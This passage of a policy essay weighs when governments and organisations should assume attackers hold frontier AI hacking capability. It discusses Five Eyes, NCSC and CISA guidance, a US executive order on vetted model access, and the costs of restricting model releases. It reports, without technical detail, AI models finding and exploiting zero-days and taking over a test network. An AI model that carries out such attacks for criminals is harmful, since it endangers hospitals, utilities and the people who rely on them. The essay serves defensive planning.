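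Many defensive measures also stop ordinary attacks. Suppose hardening saves 8 by keeping out people who try stolen passwords, regardless of which AI models attackers have. It is then worthwhile if 8 + 100*p* > 10, or *p* > 0.02. If those savings alone exceed 10, the organisation should do it even if *p* is zero.

### Which adversary, which ability and when

"Adversaries have the capability" could mean that one intelligence service has it or that most ransomware gangs do. Suppose *p*, the probability that an adversary already has the capability, is 0.9 for an intelligence service and 0.3 for criminals, and the whole gain of 50 comes from keeping the models away from criminals. An official who hears only that adversaries very probably have the capability will use 0.9 and reject the restriction. With the right figure, 0.3, the restriction has an average net benefit of 25.

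Officials also need to say which ability they assume attackers have. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, does this. It repeated Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview could find zero-days and turn them into working exploits, and added that other frontier models could find flaws too, but that building an exploit with them was not automatic. Readers could tell from this that attackers were more likely to have help with finding flaws than with exploiting them. The comparison is now out of date, as any specific claim in this field is likely to become.

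The US government has been similarly specific, commenting only on the threat to cryptography. After officials met six AI companies on 3 December, the White House said the companies' recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The wording distinguishes how soon a threat arrives from how far it spreads.

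The date matters because the two decisions take different amounts of time to carry out. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, but a hospital may need a year to replace its old servers. If *p* is 0.3 today and will be 0.9 in a year, the government should use 0.3 to decide on a restriction now, and the hospital should use a figure closer to 0.9.

In July 2026, officials could have advised any organisation needing more than a few months to replace its servers to plan as if criminals could already write complete Chrome exploits. They could have done so without claiming that the capability was everywhere, while also saying that downloadable models had not yet written such exploits in public tests and that an intelligence service might have better models.

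### The Five Eyes statement

The best-known official warning is less precise. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States) published *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a three-page statement for business leaders. They expect frontier models to exceed what the industry anticipates and to transform both attack and defence. They add: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

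The agency heads don't say that this level of capability is already widespread, or predict when criminals will have it. They say that AI "is already here", that it lowers barriers for attackers, and that adversaries are using it to work faster, but an attacker who uses a chatbot to write phishing messages would fit that description. They also say, more specifically, that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, but they don't name a model or type of adversary.

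Three readers filled the gap in different ways, and all went further than the agencies did. Uren thinks the agencies believe that nobody can keep powerful offensive AI from malicious users any longer, and that "the genie is out of the bottle". A former intelligence official writing in The Cipher Brief took the agencies to mean that models capable of serious exploitation were still months away from broad availability. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* described the attacks as still to come, although the agencies say adversaries already use AI.

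Uren may still be right about the facts. He cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Kimi did about as well as those closed models on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren also accepts that attackers can't simply ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign. His evidence supports a narrower claim than the genie metaphor implies, namely that by June open-weight models were making expert attackers faster.

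His case against restrictions doesn't follow from the agencies' advice either. They want leaders to take systems off the internet where possible, patch faster, replace unsupported equipment, tighten access, and prepare for incidents on the assumption that breaches will occur. A government can give this advice and also restrict models. The US government was doing both when the heads of CISA and the NSA's cyber security arm signed the statement, because the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was in force. We can't tell from this what the agency heads thought of the order, but both policies can make sense at once, as in the example with *p* at 0.6.

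### British advice before and after Zero Energy

In the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, from April 2026, ministers told companies that the steps against AI-driven threats were the same as those against traditional ones. Computer Weekly reports that the minister Liz Kendall wanted the country to prepare for models to improve rapidly over the next year and to "plan accordingly". She was forecasting the models' capabilities, and did not claim that criminals had them.

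In November, the British NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. According to ITPro, the centre expects repeated attacks, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states. The centre named likely adversaries and a target, which the Five Eyes agencies had not done, although "AI-powered" could describe many kinds of attack.

Some evidence suggests that such attacks were increasing. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. But ITPro gives no totals, victims may have become better at recognising AI, and one large campaign could account for much of the rise.

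The NCSC gave its most useful advice on 1 December, when AISI published its finding that two OpenAI models had taken over the Zero Energy network. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, wrote that such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also warned readers not to treat the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

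Haigh wrote that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by four to six months, so they will probably match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027 (Help Net Security). Astra came out in September 2026, so with that lag they would match it between January and March 2027. Haigh's wider range seems wise, because AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that past lags don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps.

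A company can plan with this because it knows which capability Haigh means, roughly when to expect it, and that anyone will be able to download it. If the company needs a year to rebuild its network and starts in December 2026, attackers will probably have the capability before it finishes.

Haigh also advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, because it is probably out of date. He recommended a strict form of "assume breach" for internet-facing systems that can't be scanned, patched or monitored. The owner should replace such a system or take it offline, and until then should assume that somebody may already have compromised it. He did not estimate how many of these systems intruders control, but owners don't need an estimate to follow his advice, because they can't check whether a system they can't monitor has been compromised.

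### Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, combines hardening with a light form of controlled access. It contains no claim about how far the capability has spread, but some of its measures make sense only if attackers don't yet have the newest models.

Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using this system to create a compulsory licence.

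An earlier draft had a 90-day review. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the change to 30 days because companies could do the review alongside their other preparations and release models without delay. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that he also said the system was meant only for a "meaningful step-change" in cyber abilities, not for each new version of a model. However, several versions that each fall short of a step-change could together amount to one.

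Thirty days gives officials time to test a model, but most operators need longer to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. The system also can't do much about models such as GLM-5.3, because Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that even American developers could decline, and that the government could define covered models too narrowly.

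The hardening measures don't depend on developers' cooperation in the same way. Trump ordered CISA to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies within 30 days, and to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to keep them from all scanning the same software and to get the most urgent fixes out first.

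#### What agencies have done

CISA was the first to act, issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* calls it the clearest enforceable measure for civilian agencies since the order. Agencies must rank flaws by four criteria: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they can automate the exploit, and how much control the exploit gives them. According to CyberScoop, agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four.

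CISA justified the directive by saying that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and an attack (HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*). That possibility is reason enough, because patching an exposed server within three days helps a federal agency even if the attacker doesn't use AI. In some cases agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before they installed the patch (CISA's bulletin), because patching doesn't remove someone who is already inside.

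The clearinghouse, named GOLD EAGLE, followed on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had begun receiving and ranking reported flaws and coordinating the checking of scans, but published no figures for how many flaws had been fixed. The order came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in the 2027 financial year.

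The administration finished its voluntary framework by early August and kept it secret. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry didn't know which models it covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive", but neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

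One reason to keep the tests classified is that a detailed list of what worries the NSA would also interest attackers. But a small bank needs to know which attacker abilities to plan for. It also can't ask for a covered model if it doesn't know which models are covered, and the government had not named them when the clearinghouse opened, according to American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*. A rural hospital that gets a model may have nobody to run it. The government could keep the tests classified and still publish a short description of each ability attackers are likely to gain in the next year.

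### The letter from more than 100 companies

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies also warned about AI-enabled attacks in an open letter, which OpenAI published. They predict that these attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months as models around the world improve, and they think defenders have limited time to prepare.

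This is a forecast that the capability will soon be widespread. A "defenders' window" would make no sense if attackers already had everything defenders have. The signatories therefore disagree with the strongest version of Uren's claim, even though they make many of the same recommendations.

They ask every organisation to treat security as an incident that takes priority over everything except critical business operations. Organisations should use cheap models to check most of their systems, and the best models for the hardest problems. If an operator can't patch a system without interrupting an essential service, it should protect the system another way and test that this works. Governments should pay for defence where essential services lack staff or money, and AI companies should provide access, funding and training.

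The letter matters more as a warning than as a promise. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* points out that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. Many of them also sell what they recommend. Their forecast still looks reasonable, because GLM-5.3's parameters became public before the end of the month and CrowdStrike recorded a steep rise in attacks by AI agents that autumn.

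### Spending on the wrong threat

An organisation that takes the planning assumption too literally can end up less safe. Suppose a clinic can afford only one of two measures, each costing 10. A specialised system for detecting AI agents would avert a loss of 100 if attackers have the capability and nothing otherwise. Better logins and tested backups would avert a loss of 30 from ordinary attacks either way, and another 60 if attackers have the capability.

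| Measure | Average loss averted at *p* = 0.6 | At *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised detection | 60 | 100 |
| Logins and backups | 66 | 90 |

The clinic should choose logins and backups unless *p* is above 0.75. If *p* is below that, planning as though it were 1 leads the clinic to buy the wrong thing. Assuming *p* is 1 works well for deciding whether a cheap precaution is worth having at all, but when precautions compete for the same money, the clinic needs to estimate *p*.

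Vendors have a commercial reason to encourage the mistake, since "AI attackers are already here" sells specialised products better than it sells backups. A manager may also make the serious error of giving up on the basics, believing that nothing can stop an attacker with the best models. Most of the incidents at large British organisations began through the four familiar routes listed in the NCSC's annual report, which include phishing and misused accounts. Some of those attackers may have used zero-days, so ordinary weaknesses were not necessarily always to blame. But organisations can take measures against all four routes without knowing whether the attacker uses AI.

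Officials have mostly avoided encouraging this mistake. The Five Eyes agency heads say their recommended actions are not new, and Haigh says the same of his. None of the four criteria in CISA's directive concerns whether an attacker used AI. An agency that follows the directive will repair an exposed server that criminals are already attacking before it prepares for a sophisticated exploit that nobody has yet seen.

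### Excusing a careless release

A developer can also misuse the assumption by arguing that, if everyone is supposed to plan as though attackers had the capability, releasing a model that provides it can do no harm. In the two-decision example, this amounts to setting *p* to 1 when deciding on a restriction. The restriction then shows no benefit and always comes out worse than no restriction, whatever capability attackers really have.

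Acting on the argument can also make it true. Suppose two companies each have a model that attackers can't match. Each could cite the other's model as proof that the capability is spreading, and publish its own model's parameters. Attackers would then have both models, which would make the companies' claim appear correct.

The cautious assumption for a hospital choosing its defences is that attackers have the capability, but for a developer deciding whether to publish a model's parameters, it is that they don't. If a hospital wrongly assumes that attackers have the capability, it wastes 10, though the money may still stop some ordinary attacks. A developer that publishes on the same wrong assumption gives up the 50 that a restriction would have gained, and can't take the model back.

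Every restriction on a model also hinders defenders, so developers should not always withhold their models. But a developer who says attackers already have an equivalent tool should name the tool, let outsiders test it on the same tasks and count only tools that nobody can withdraw. Advice to hospitals is no substitute for that evidence. Agencies could make this confusion less likely by stating in their warnings that the advice is about defence and is not an estimate of what attackers have.

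### Relying on a barrier that has gone

The opposite mistake is to keep assuming that attacks are difficult after they have become easy. In 2025, a company might have found a flaw and reasonably left it unfixed because exploiting it would have taken a specialist two weeks. By 2026, Mythos Preview could do some work of this kind cheaply, but the company may still list the flaw as hard to exploit. Haigh's advice to review old risk analyses matters because the company can be in danger without anyone making a new mistake.

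Restrictions on closed models can add to this false comfort. A utility may read that only vetted users can get the most dangerous models and conclude that its own repairs can wait. The restriction was meant to give it time to make those repairs. If it waits instead, it will be no safer when a downloadable model becomes as capable, and it probably won't find out the day that happens.

Waiting for evidence of misuse is risky because developers can't see what criminals do with downloaded models, so the first clear evidence may be a successful attack. The Singapore agency said it had no indications of misuse. That was useful to know at the time, but it would have been a poor reason to postpone a repair that takes a year.

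With the invented figures, an organisation that does nothing at *p* = 0.6 saves 10 but loses 60 on average. Few real choices are so one-sided. Replacing a power plant's control system costs far more than tightening its logins, and it is worth paying for a better estimate of *p* before doing such expensive work. Meanwhile, the operator can disconnect the old equipment from the office network, which costs little and also keeps out attackers who have no AI model.
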